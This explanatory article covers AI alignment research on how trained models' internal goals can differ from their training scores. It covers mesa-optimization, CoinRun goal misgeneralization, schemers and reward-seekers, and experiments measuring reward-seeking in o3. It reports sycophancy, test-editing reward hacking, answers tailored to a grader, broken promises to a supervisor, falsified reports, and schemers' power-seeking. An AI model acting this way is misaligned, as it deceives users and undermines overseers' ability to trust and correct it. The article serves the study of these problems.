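# Internal goals and external measures in trained AI systems, and why reading the goal matters for alignment

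## What is the difference between the score a system is trained on and the goal it learns?

Developers train a modern AI system by choosing a way to score its behavior. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system over many rounds to raise its scores. Nobody writes out the rules for its behavior. AI alignment is the field that tries to make such systems pursue what their designers intend. One of its basic observations is that a system can finish training with excellent scores and still pursue something other than the score, or something its designers never had in mind.

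*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything. Its example is a bottle cap, which people designed to keep water in a bottle but which has no goal, because nothing in the cap searches for ways to keep the water in. A neural network might also contain no search, or it might contain one, in which case we can ask what that search optimizes for.

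### Four things that "goal" can mean

Suppose a telephone company trains a language model to answer its customers. Customers rate each conversation from one to five, and the company trains the model on those ratings. Four things in this example need separate names.

- The *intended target* is what the company wants the model to bring about: phone lines that work and bills that are right.
- The *measurement function* is the outside procedure that turns observations of the model into a score. Here it is the customer survey.
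- The *internal goal* is whatever inside the trained model sets which outcomes it selects actions for.
- The *observed behaviour* is what the model writes in the conversations that somebody can check.

The company picked the target and the survey and can read the transcripts, but it did not pick the model's internal goal. The model might have learned to pursue solved problems, pleased customers or high ratings. In most conversations all three goals lead to the same reply, because a customer whose line works again is pleased and gives a five.

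Models with these different goals can behave differently in awkward cases. Suppose a customer is convinced that a new router will fix the fault, but the model has good evidence that the problem is in the cable outside. A model that aims to solve problems would explain this and risk a low rating. A model that aims to please customers would agree and send the router. A model that aims for high ratings might also send the router, but make sure the survey goes out before it arrives, so that the customer can respond before finding out that it doesn't fix the fault.

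On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, not only flattering users but also validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the explanation that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. We therefore know how the measurement function changed and how the model behaved, but not what goal, if any, it learned. OpenAI wrote that the update "aimed to please the user", but that describes the replies. The model may have been selecting for pleased users or for clicks, or it may have had no such aim and simply picked up an agreeable manner.

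### Where the score goes during training

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its *weights* are the numbers set during training. A large language model has billions of them, and they normally stay fixed while the model answers. The network's *activations* are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they differ from one conversation to the next. If a trained model has a goal, it stores that goal in its weights and carries it out through its activations.

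A language model first learns to predict text, a stage that developers call pretraining. Reinforcement learning, the stage that uses a score or "reward", usually comes afterwards. Sam Ringer gives a plain account of it in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, which for the telephone company comes to this:

1. The model holds a batch of conversations.
2. A program outside the model turns each customer's rating into a score.
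3. The learning algorithm changes the weights slightly, so that the replies from well-scored conversations become more likely and the replies from badly scored ones less likely.
4. The model, with its new weights and no memory of the last batch, starts on the next.

A textbook method called the gradient bandit algorithm does the same thing on a scale small enough to work by hand. Imagine a model with only two possible replies, *diagnose* and *flatter*. It keeps one preference number, H, for each. Both start at 0, which makes each reply 50% likely. The model happens to diagnose, and the customer gives a 5 where the average so far is 3. The rule for the chosen reply is

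new H = old H + α × (rating − average rating) × (1 − p)

where p is the probability the reply had and α is a step size, say 0.1. The preference for diagnosing rises to 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A matching rule lowers the preference for flattering to −0.1, and the model will now diagnose about 55% of the time.

The customer's 5 was a multiplier in this calculation. The model now contains only two numbers, 0.1 and −0.1. They aren't estimates of a rating, since adding a thousand to both would not change the model's behaviour. A real language model has vastly more numbers to adjust, but the score is used in much the same way. Ringer compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. Their descendants sit on command even though no dog was ever rewarded with a biscuit.

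The score therefore need not appear inside the model. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) point out that a trained system's output no longer depends on the training objective once training is over. If the company scrapped its survey after training, the model would behave the same way. Designers can give the model the score as an input, and a language model's pretraining data may include text about customer surveys, but the training procedure works without either. Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that by default the model does not know the reward, so training amounts to a blind search for something that works.

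### Does a trained system want its reward?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has argued that people mistake reward for a trained agent's goal. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he describes reward as a tool that chisels circuits into a network. When an agent gets reward for putting trash away, the update strengthens whatever computations led to that act, such as recognising trash or steering towards the bin. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if those thoughts helped choose the action.

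Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents whose goal is high reward. If it did, evolution's selection for genetic fitness should have produced humans who care how common their genes are, and most do not. Selecting for reward also selects, equally strongly, for anything that reliably goes along with reward. If fixing the line always earns a five, training favours a model whose goal is to fix lines just as much as one whose goal is to get fives.

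Turner also sets a demanding standard for wanting reward. If the agent could have only one, it would have to reliably choose reward over completing the task. A customer service model that wanted reward in this sense would prefer a rating of five from a customer whose line is still dead to a rating of two from a customer whose line works.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris accept most of this mechanism in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), but they think it could well produce reward-seeking. In their model, a motivation gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes scores well, and seeking reward does about as well by that standard as anything can. But a system with some unrelated long-term aim might also earn high scores as a means to that aim, and a combination of narrow motives could produce the same scores.

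When the score has flaws, a model that pursues what the designers intended tends to do worse than one that pursues the score. If customers give fives for refunds they are not owed, a model that aims for correct bills will score lower than one that aims for high ratings, and each such case pushes training away from the intended goal. New kinds of tasks also favor a model that pursues the score, because it can work out what the grader will reward and start scoring at once, while a model that relies on a collection of habits has none that apply.

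Mallen and Shlegeris think this leaves the question open. Training never runs to the limit, and they think many current models probably finish it without trying some of the tricks that would have raised their scores. Habits from pretraining also survive later training.

Pretraining also weakens one of Turner's original arguments, as he has since acknowledged. He had reasoned that an agent has no concept of reward early in training, so thoughts about reward would arrive too late to become its main motive. But language models have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts that are already there. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimiser by itself, although Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found that one model sided more with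 its supposed grader as training went on. His point about definitions, that nothing in the update rule turns the score into the goal, seems right regardless. Experiments are needed to find out whether a capable system learns the score as its goal anyway.

### Inner and outer alignment

Much of the writing on this subject uses terms from the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. The learning algorithm is an optimizer, and its objective (the *base objective*) is the training score. The network it produces is sometimes an optimizer too, in which case they call the network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*.

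The *outer alignment problem* is to close the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective. The *inner alignment problem* is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. For the telephone company, the outer problem is whether the survey captures what the company wants, and the inner problem is whether the model's goal matches the survey. The paper adds that there may be no mesa-objective, since a network can do its task without running any search.

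"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) illustrates an inner alignment failure with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. During training, a reward for reaching something red would give the same scores. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for either. The paper calls a system *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the reward on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The maze agent was a thought experiment, but researchers have since produced failures of the same type in game-playing agents.

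*Risks from Learned Optimization* also distinguishes the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which is the objective an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. The paper avoids defining goals by behaviour alone, because then even a bottle cap would have a goal, namely to behave like a bottle cap.

Several researchers now think the split does more harm than good. Turner objects to the plan it suggests, which is to write a score that captures what people want and then get the system to adopt that score as its goal. He thinks both steps are extremely hard and neither is necessary, because a score can produce a goal it doesn't resemble. Even if the plan worked, an agent scored on how many diamonds it makes would care about the evaluations rather than the diamonds. Similarly, a service model perfectly aligned to the survey would care about survey results, and would always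 have a reason to look for the survey's mistakes. Turner would rather use whatever scores produce a model that cares about working phone lines.

The terms are also hard to use for sorting failures because the same failure can be inner or outer depending on how the score is described. Suppose customers rated accurately throughout training, but after release the model starts using vouchers to get fives from them. The failure is inner if the score was "whether the customer's problem was solved", since the model has departed from it, but outer if the score was "the number the customer enters", since vouchers earn full marks. The training data fit both descriptions because vouchers never came up, and ratings that no customer gave cannot have changed the weights. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, says in an interview quoted by Turner that he does not think one can look at a system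 and label its parts as outer or inner. He mostly uses the words for a two-step strategy of the kind Turner argues against.

Hubinger himself now uses the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" more loosely. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check.

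### Target states and success metrics

"Internal goal" can mean a *target state*, which is a condition of the world that a system's actions aim at, such as a customer's line working by tonight. It can also mean a *success metric*, a quantity by which the system ranks states as better or worse. A chess program can have both. It plays for checkmate, its target state, and uses a numerical evaluation of the board to judge which positions are more promising along the way.

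The difference between a target state and a success metric bears on the dispute about reward. A system that keeps learning while it works has to decide when to stick with a reply that does well and when to try one that might do better, and it needs a common measure to compare them. For such a system, reward is arguably a success metric even if none of its plans has reward as a target state. Once a model's weights are frozen, the company's survey no longer changes it, and it is guided by whatever targets, and whatever metric of its own, training left behind. Someone looking for the goal inside a network could therefore be looking for a representation of a particular outcome or for a number that goes up as outcomes improve.

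### Probes and steering

A common tool for looking inside a network is the *probe*, a small model trained to predict some fact from another network's activations. To build one for the service model, researchers would record its activations in conversations where they know whether the customer was angry, fit a simple classifier, often a weighted sum of the activations, and test it on new conversations. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) applies probes to the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A probe that predicts well shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

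*Steering* means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change what it does. Researchers might add the pattern that the probe associates with anger and see whether the model starts apologising to a calm customer. If it does, that is evidence that the pattern affects the replies, but it isn't evidence about the model's goal. Knowing that a customer is angry is nearly as useful to a model whose goal is to get lines fixed as to one whose goal is to get fives.

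## Why can training results not show which goal was learned?

Suppose the telephone company's training data contain no cases like the customer who insists on a new router. The goals of working lines, pleased customers and fives then all predict the same replies, so no number of recorded conversations can show which one the model learned. This problem is called *underdetermination*, which means that several hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. The best-known demonstration in a trained system comes from a video game.

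### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple game to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so developers can train an agent on as many as they like.

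Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged monsters competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. The developers wanted the agents to get the coin and rewarded only that, so the reward was not at fault. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

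In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, only slightly more often than a control that picked at random between three rightward moves. The control got it 55.50% of the time because the coin is often on the way. In one test level, the trained agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

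### What one moved coin is worth

Bayes' rule shows why the training levels were no help. To compare "go right" with "get the coin", we update the odds like this:

odds after = odds before × P(behaviour if the goal is "go right") / P(behaviour if the goal is "get the coin")

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. In a training level, the agent would run to the right under either goal, so the ratio is 1. Each level therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and if they started even, they are still even after 100,000 levels.

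Now suppose the coin is on a ledge away from the agent's route, where an agent that aims for coins would miss it 5% of the time through clumsiness and an agent that aims to go right would miss it 90% of the time. If the agent runs past the coin, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, so a single level moves even odds to 18 to 1 in favour of "go right". Collecting a coin in the agent's path is much weaker evidence. An agent that goes right collects a randomly placed coin about 55% of the time, so if a coin-seeking agent would get it 95% of the time, a collected coin shifts the odds towards "get the coin" by a factor of only 1.7.

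This calculation only compares goals that somebody has thought of. An agent that had learned either "go right" or "go to the end wall" would run past a moved coin. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is therefore slightly misleading when it describes the agent as heading for the coin's original location.

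The wall test also showed a mismatch between two parts of the agent: the *actor*, which chooses the moves, and the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. The actor still ran through the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have wrongly predicted that it would stop there.

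### Can more varied training fix this?

In CoinRun, more varied training can largely fix agents' failure to collect a coin that has been moved. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere.

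Armstrong and colleagues instead gave their agent footage, without rewards, from levels where the coin had been moved. Their algorithm produced two candidate rewards, and a person could pick the right one by comparing two pictures. After that one bit of feedback and some further training, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. This is a clear improvement, but the agent still missed the coin more than a quarter of the time, and the algorithm is proprietary.

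All of these remedies needed levels in which the coin had moved. Such levels are easy to make once somebody suspects that the agent may be learning "go right", but the original game had endlessly varied levels and none of them separated that goal from getting the coin. Small changes in position may also not be enough. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

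A rule of thumb for predicting which features a network will tend to favour may work in one experiment and fail in the next. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026) also used a maze game, but found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually mattered more than colour.

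Brown and Young did find that their agents' preferences were largely consistent. They trained 108 agents to fetch one kind of object, or one kind and then another, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Giving each object a single score predicted which of a pair an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. After the second stage of training, agents often still favored features of the first goal, even when those features no longer brought any reward.

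They also built a simple model, with 57 fitted numbers, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. This is encouraging, because developers know their own training history. But Brown and Young had to fit the model to choices that agents made outside training, so training scores alone are not enough to build it. They also used only one network design, in small mazes, and trained each agent only once.

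### Three mathematical results

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the CoinRun problem. In the paper, a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every situation that training covers. If the two goals diverge badly in other situations, and the training method does not favor either of two agents that perform equally well in training, the method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

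One of their examples is a model that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would say rather than whether the code is correct. These two goals lead to different labels only when the code has a bug the engineer would miss. The proof shows that this can happen, not that it's likely. Brown and Young's results on shape and colour suggest that real training methods are more likely to produce some goals than others, even when all of them fit the training data.

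An older result concerns *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which additions leave the best policy unchanged. The formula, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it, is

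R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here an action a takes the agent from state s to state s′. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, as long as final states get 0.

Suppose the service model gets a reward of 10 when a line is fixed and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 2 for "fault reported", 5 for "cause known", −3 for "router sent" and 0 for "line fixed". On the direct route, the new reward pays 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 for finding the cause and 10 − 5 = 5 for the repair. It looks like the reward of a model that cares about diagnosis as well as repairs. But compare the discounted totals:

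| Route | Total under R | Total under R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reported, cause known, line fixed | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Fault reported, router sent, cause known, line fixed | 8.1 | 6.1 |

Both routes lose exactly 2, so the direct route is still better by the same margin. The value added on reaching a state is subtracted on leaving it, so the only net loss is the starting state's value of 2. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant, can alter the best policy in some environment.

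Skalse and colleagues work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data. The amount depends on the source of the data, but watching an expert's behaviour never rules out potential shaping. This doesn't affect predictions of what an optimal agent will do, because the original and shaped rewards make the same actions optimal in every environment. It matters more when trying to read the goal inside a network. A researcher might find a value assigned to diagnosis in a model that behaves exactly as if its only goal were repairs.

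Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an agent's reward is much harder to infer from its behaviour if we don't know how rational the agent is. Their paper is about inferring what humans want, but the mathematics applies to any policy. They split an agent into a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour. We observe only the policy, p(R). For any reward and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward, since a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the same policy.

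Suppose a customer service model sends a router whenever a customer asks for one. It might want to please customers and be good at it, or it might want to annoy them but plan so badly that it always picks the least annoying reply. It might also want nothing and just follow a habit. We could not rule out any of these explanations even if we knew exactly what the model would do in every possible conversation.

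Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor doesn't eliminate the silly explanations. Reversing both the reward and the planner makes the description hardly any longer, so wanting annoyed customers and planning backwards is about as simple as wanting pleased ones and planning well. The habit explanation is probably simpler than either. Their argument assumes a reasonable language for measuring simplicity, and they conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as rational, not that the task is hopeless.

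For trained AI systems, some of those assumptions seem easy to defend. A system that scores well across thousands of varied tasks probably isn't planning backwards. Langosco and colleagues make a similar assumption in their definition of goal misgeneralisation. They ask whether pursuit of some goal explains a run better than a fixed routine does. In a small grid world, this gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, against about 0.07 for one that had got stuck. But the method needs a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and it quickly requires too much computation in larger environments. Assuming competence also doesn't solve the CoinRun problem, because a competent agent could have either goal, "go right" or "get the coin".

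### Which goals could earn a top score?

For a language model the candidate goals are more varied than "left" and "right". Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, introduced in the previous section, is a way of working out which of them would survive training. It uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a model that learns to write code, the main path is roughly this:

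actions → tests passed and approval from a reward model → reward → influence after release → long-term effects on the world

A *reward model* is a separate network that scores answers, usually after training on human preferences. A high reward strengthens the influence of whatever computation inside the model being trained led to the actions.

To assess a goal, we find its place on the graph and ask whether a system that pursued it competently would also gain influence.

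- *Fitness-seekers* aim for influence itself or for something just before it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* aim for something after it, such as as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and earn reward only as a means to that end.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower motives from earlier on the path, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the reward model in conversation. Each motive only has to work in its own kind of task.

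A model can also learn a goal that rises with the reward without causing it. For example, a model might want a high number in the log file where developers record the reward. As long as its best method is to pass the tests, it does well in training, because passing them raises both the reward and the logged number. If it learns to edit the file directly, it loses that advantage in training.

Members of all three groups can reach the highest possible score, so the likelihood ratio between them is again 1, and the score doesn't help tell them apart. After release they could behave very differently. A schemer has reason to seek power because power is useful for almost any long-term goal, while a model with a mixture of narrow motives may behave much as it did in training.

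Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the same problem among models in a single group. One model might aim for reward on the whole task, and another for the reward that follows its current action. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of a task, so the two quantities are equal at every step. The two models would then behave identically in training, but the second might be safer, since it would be nearly impossible to take over the world in one action.

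If scores can't show which goal a network learned, we have to rely on arguments about what networks tend to learn. Reward-seeking has an advantage over narrow habits in new kinds of tasks, and schemers share it because they also have one goal for every situation. But scheming needs an extra step of reasoning, from the long-term goal to the usefulness of reward. That step may never make a difference in training, so the network could lose it. One argument for expecting scheming is that there are far more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, but this argument is weak unless we know how likely a network is to learn each of them.

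Redwood Research describes a possible equivalent of the moved coin, which it calls an *honest test*. Developers give a model real control over its own reward in a sealed environment and truthfully tell it this. A model whose only goal is current reward should set the reward to the maximum. A model whose goal is to stay in use should decline, because it would predict that the developers won't release a model that accepts. A well-behaved model would also decline, so the test can't distinguish between those two.

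The model also has to believe the offer, and training it on the results may teach it to distrust such offers. Højmark and colleagues instead instil contrasting beliefs in the model about what the grader rewards. CoinRun agents were easier to test because they did not know about the test, but a capable model that recognises a test can behave as the developers hope, which moves the likelihood ratio back towards 1.

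Mallen has since acknowledged that the behavioural selection model omits some important influences, above all reflection. A capable system might think about its own aims and revise them, and Mallen thinks this could matter more than anything in the model's graph. Systems that share memories or communicate might also pass aims to one another after release, much as people do through culture. Even a perfect account of which goals training favoured could then soon be out of date.

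### Recovering objectives from the outside

Developers often don't know in detail what their own reward encourages, especially when the reward comes from a reward model. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a program that tries to express such a reward as a short list of objectives in plain English. It needs the reward and a series of *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training, but it doesn't use the model's activations. It doesn't assume there is one known objective to find, unlike an earlier audit in which teams searched for an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

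The program builds its list one objective at a time:

1. It uses the current list to predict the reward and, from a random sample of prompts, picks those where the predictions are worst.
2. A language model compares the answers that successive checkpoints gave to these prompts and proposes objectives that would explain how the answers changed.
3. The program selects the proposal that most improves the predictions. It keeps the proposal only if other language models can score answers against it consistently, and if those scores follow a predictable curve over training.
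4. It repeats the process up to a limit that the user sets.

In one run, Chen and colleagues applied Obj-Disco to a model trained for helpfulness. Its list of objectives gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear advice, 0.27 to longer answers, and 0.08 to "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", which presumably nobody intended. Over 34 runs, Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective 58.8% of the time. Using a list of 15 objectives written in advance found one 44.1% of the time, and asking a language model to propose objectives from a random sample never did. Obj-Disco is an advance on both, but a developer who ran it once would still have about a 40% chance of missing the problem.

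To check the lists, Chen and colleagues trained new models on the recovered objectives. These models consistently earned over 90% as much of the original reward as models trained on it directly. This figure may slightly overstate how well the method works, since it doesn't subtract what a model would have earned before any of this training. The results were more modest when human judges saw an answer from the original model and picked the most similar of four others. They chose the one from Obj-Disco's model 35.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

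Chen and colleagues say they aim to discover the objectives a model has learned. But each objective is a rule for scoring an answer to a prompt, and their program, Obj-Disco, chooses the rules that best predict the reward. Suppose the telephone company ran it and found that agreeing with customers raises its survey scores. A model that valued agreement and one that agreed only to get fives could have given the same answers at every checkpoint. Obj-Disco would then produce the same list for both, and new models trained on that list would earn the same reward.

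## Do current models pursue the score itself?

A customer service model might agree with customers because agreement is its goal or because agreement gets high survey scores. If the model came to believe that the survey now rewarded frank disagreement, it would keep agreeing if its goal was agreement, but start disagreeing if its goal was high scores. We can therefore learn something about a model's goal by changing what it believes about the score and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

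Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran this experiment on several language models, including unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for signs of scheming. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model has some internal picture of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. The grader can be a program that scores answers in training, a later test, or a monitor that watches the model at work. A model may seek reward only in some settings, for example in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

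### Reward-seeking, reward hacking and metagaming

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by a route the designers did not want. A model can do this without any idea of a grader. For example, a coding model might have picked up a habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped. Conversely, a reward-seeker that thinks its grader wants clean, correct code may write such code and never cheat.

*Metagaming* is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) found that metagaming became more common over part of o3's training, in tests of both alignment and engineering ability. In a task that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same. A model that metagames isn't necessarily a reward-seeker,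 since it could work out what the grader rewards and then ignore it.

Researchers find metagaming by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before answering. In one case, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray description of a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues picked this example because it is striking, so it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. Counting such passages wouldn't settle that either, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and long, wandering reasoning often has no clear connection to what the model finally does.

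### How to change what a model believes about its grader

The cheapest method is to put the belief in the prompt, but a capable model may see this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because that was what the real graders would reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore used *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF), which trains a model on invented documents that treat a false claim as fact. It has four steps:

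1. Researchers describe a world in which the claim is true, such as one where OpenAI's code graders give higher scores to programs with single quotation marks.
2. A language model breaks the description into separate facts.
3. The same language model expands the facts into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
4. The researchers train the model they want to test to predict the text of these documents, much as in pretraining.

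The documents cover what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond to it, because the model might otherwise copy the behaviour it had read about.

Giving a model a single new belief is not enough to tell whether it aims to please its grader. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers *list comprehensions*, a compact way of building a list in Python, to ordinary loops. If it starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions too. The paper calls this second possibility *belief transfer*, and it confounded the first experiments. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions to please them.

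To avoid this, the researchers train the model on documents in which the grader favors comprehensions and users want loops, so the model can't satisfy both. The model might still write comprehensions out of habit, so they train a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed and compare the two.

### The grader gap

For any feature f of a program, such as the use of comprehensions, Højmark and colleagues define

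grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f, other authority wants not-f) − rate of f (grader wants not-f, other authority wants f)

Suppose, for illustration, that the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 35%. The gap is 45 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both the grader and users might use comprehensions 60% of the time in both copies, for a gap of 0. A model that followed users might have rates of 35% and 80%, for a gap of −45.

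A model that already uses comprehensions 95% of the time has little room to use more, so the paper reports many of its results as differences in log-odds rather than percentage points. In the invented example, the difference is ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.35/0.65) = 1.39 + 0.62, or about 2.0.

The researchers tested two other neutral choices besides comprehensions: single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors or stops at the first one. They pitted the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which they expected to matter least.

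### Does the method find what is already known to be there?

Nobody knows in advance which authority an ordinary model favours. Højmark and colleagues therefore also tried the method on *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known trait. They started with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, and trained one version to please the grader, another to please users and another to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the gaps always matched the authority each version was trained to please. With comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

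The version that pleased users did worse on three other sets of coding tasks, where its average gap slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method. They say the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and that this version had learned its trait least reliably. The evidence that it learned its trait least reliably is mixed. When asked which authority it served, it named users only 82% of the time, while the other two versions named their own targets 94% and 99% of the time. But when it had to act on conflicting wishes, it sided with users 72% of the time, about as often as the other versions sided with their targets.

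Training moved the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks, so changes in the gap seem more reliable than which side it favours. A small gap in the grader's favour is therefore weak evidence that a model cares more about graders than about users.

More independent evidence comes from two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. Both were rewarded only for passing the tests, and both had learned to edit them. In the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the coding training seems to have strengthened a broader tendency to please graders. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap during training could warn developers that they are rewarding something they didn't intend.

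The other model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, moved only from 2 to 15 points. This matches Redwood's impression that Kimi had taken to reward hacking less strongly. Model families may also differ. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes the gpt-oss family as much more prone than the Qwen 3 family to carry hacking from one coding problem to others. But the documents may also have worked less well on Kimi because they were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which might have little relevance to another company's model. In one set of tasks, Kimi's reasoning mentioned what it had read about error handling only about 1% of the time. A small gap can mean that a model isn't pursuing a high score from its grader, or just that it didn't recall the new belief during the task.

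### What happened during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a training run meant to improve o3's capabilities, without any safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, covering every combination of authorities and coding styles, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour was larger at the latest checkpoint than at the earliest, whichever authority the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to anyone they had read about.

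The rise in the grader's gap over users was clear on the short Python exercises, but on tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap more likely fell than rose.

Quotation marks don't matter much, so the researchers then used the same method on honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the two swapped places. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by using it. It broke its promise this often:

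| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the 9% is the striking figure. This model could keep a promise, and it usually did once it believed its grader wanted honesty. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a task where the model had to falsify a regulatory report to avoid penalties.

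The later checkpoints also recalled the documents more often, which could confound the comparison. Among the longest stretches of reasoning in ten of the task sets, the earliest checkpoint mentioned them about 1% of the time and the latest about 11%. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still very probably grew. This check relies on few answers, since it discarded almost 99% or more of the early checkpoint's answers in each of those ten sets.

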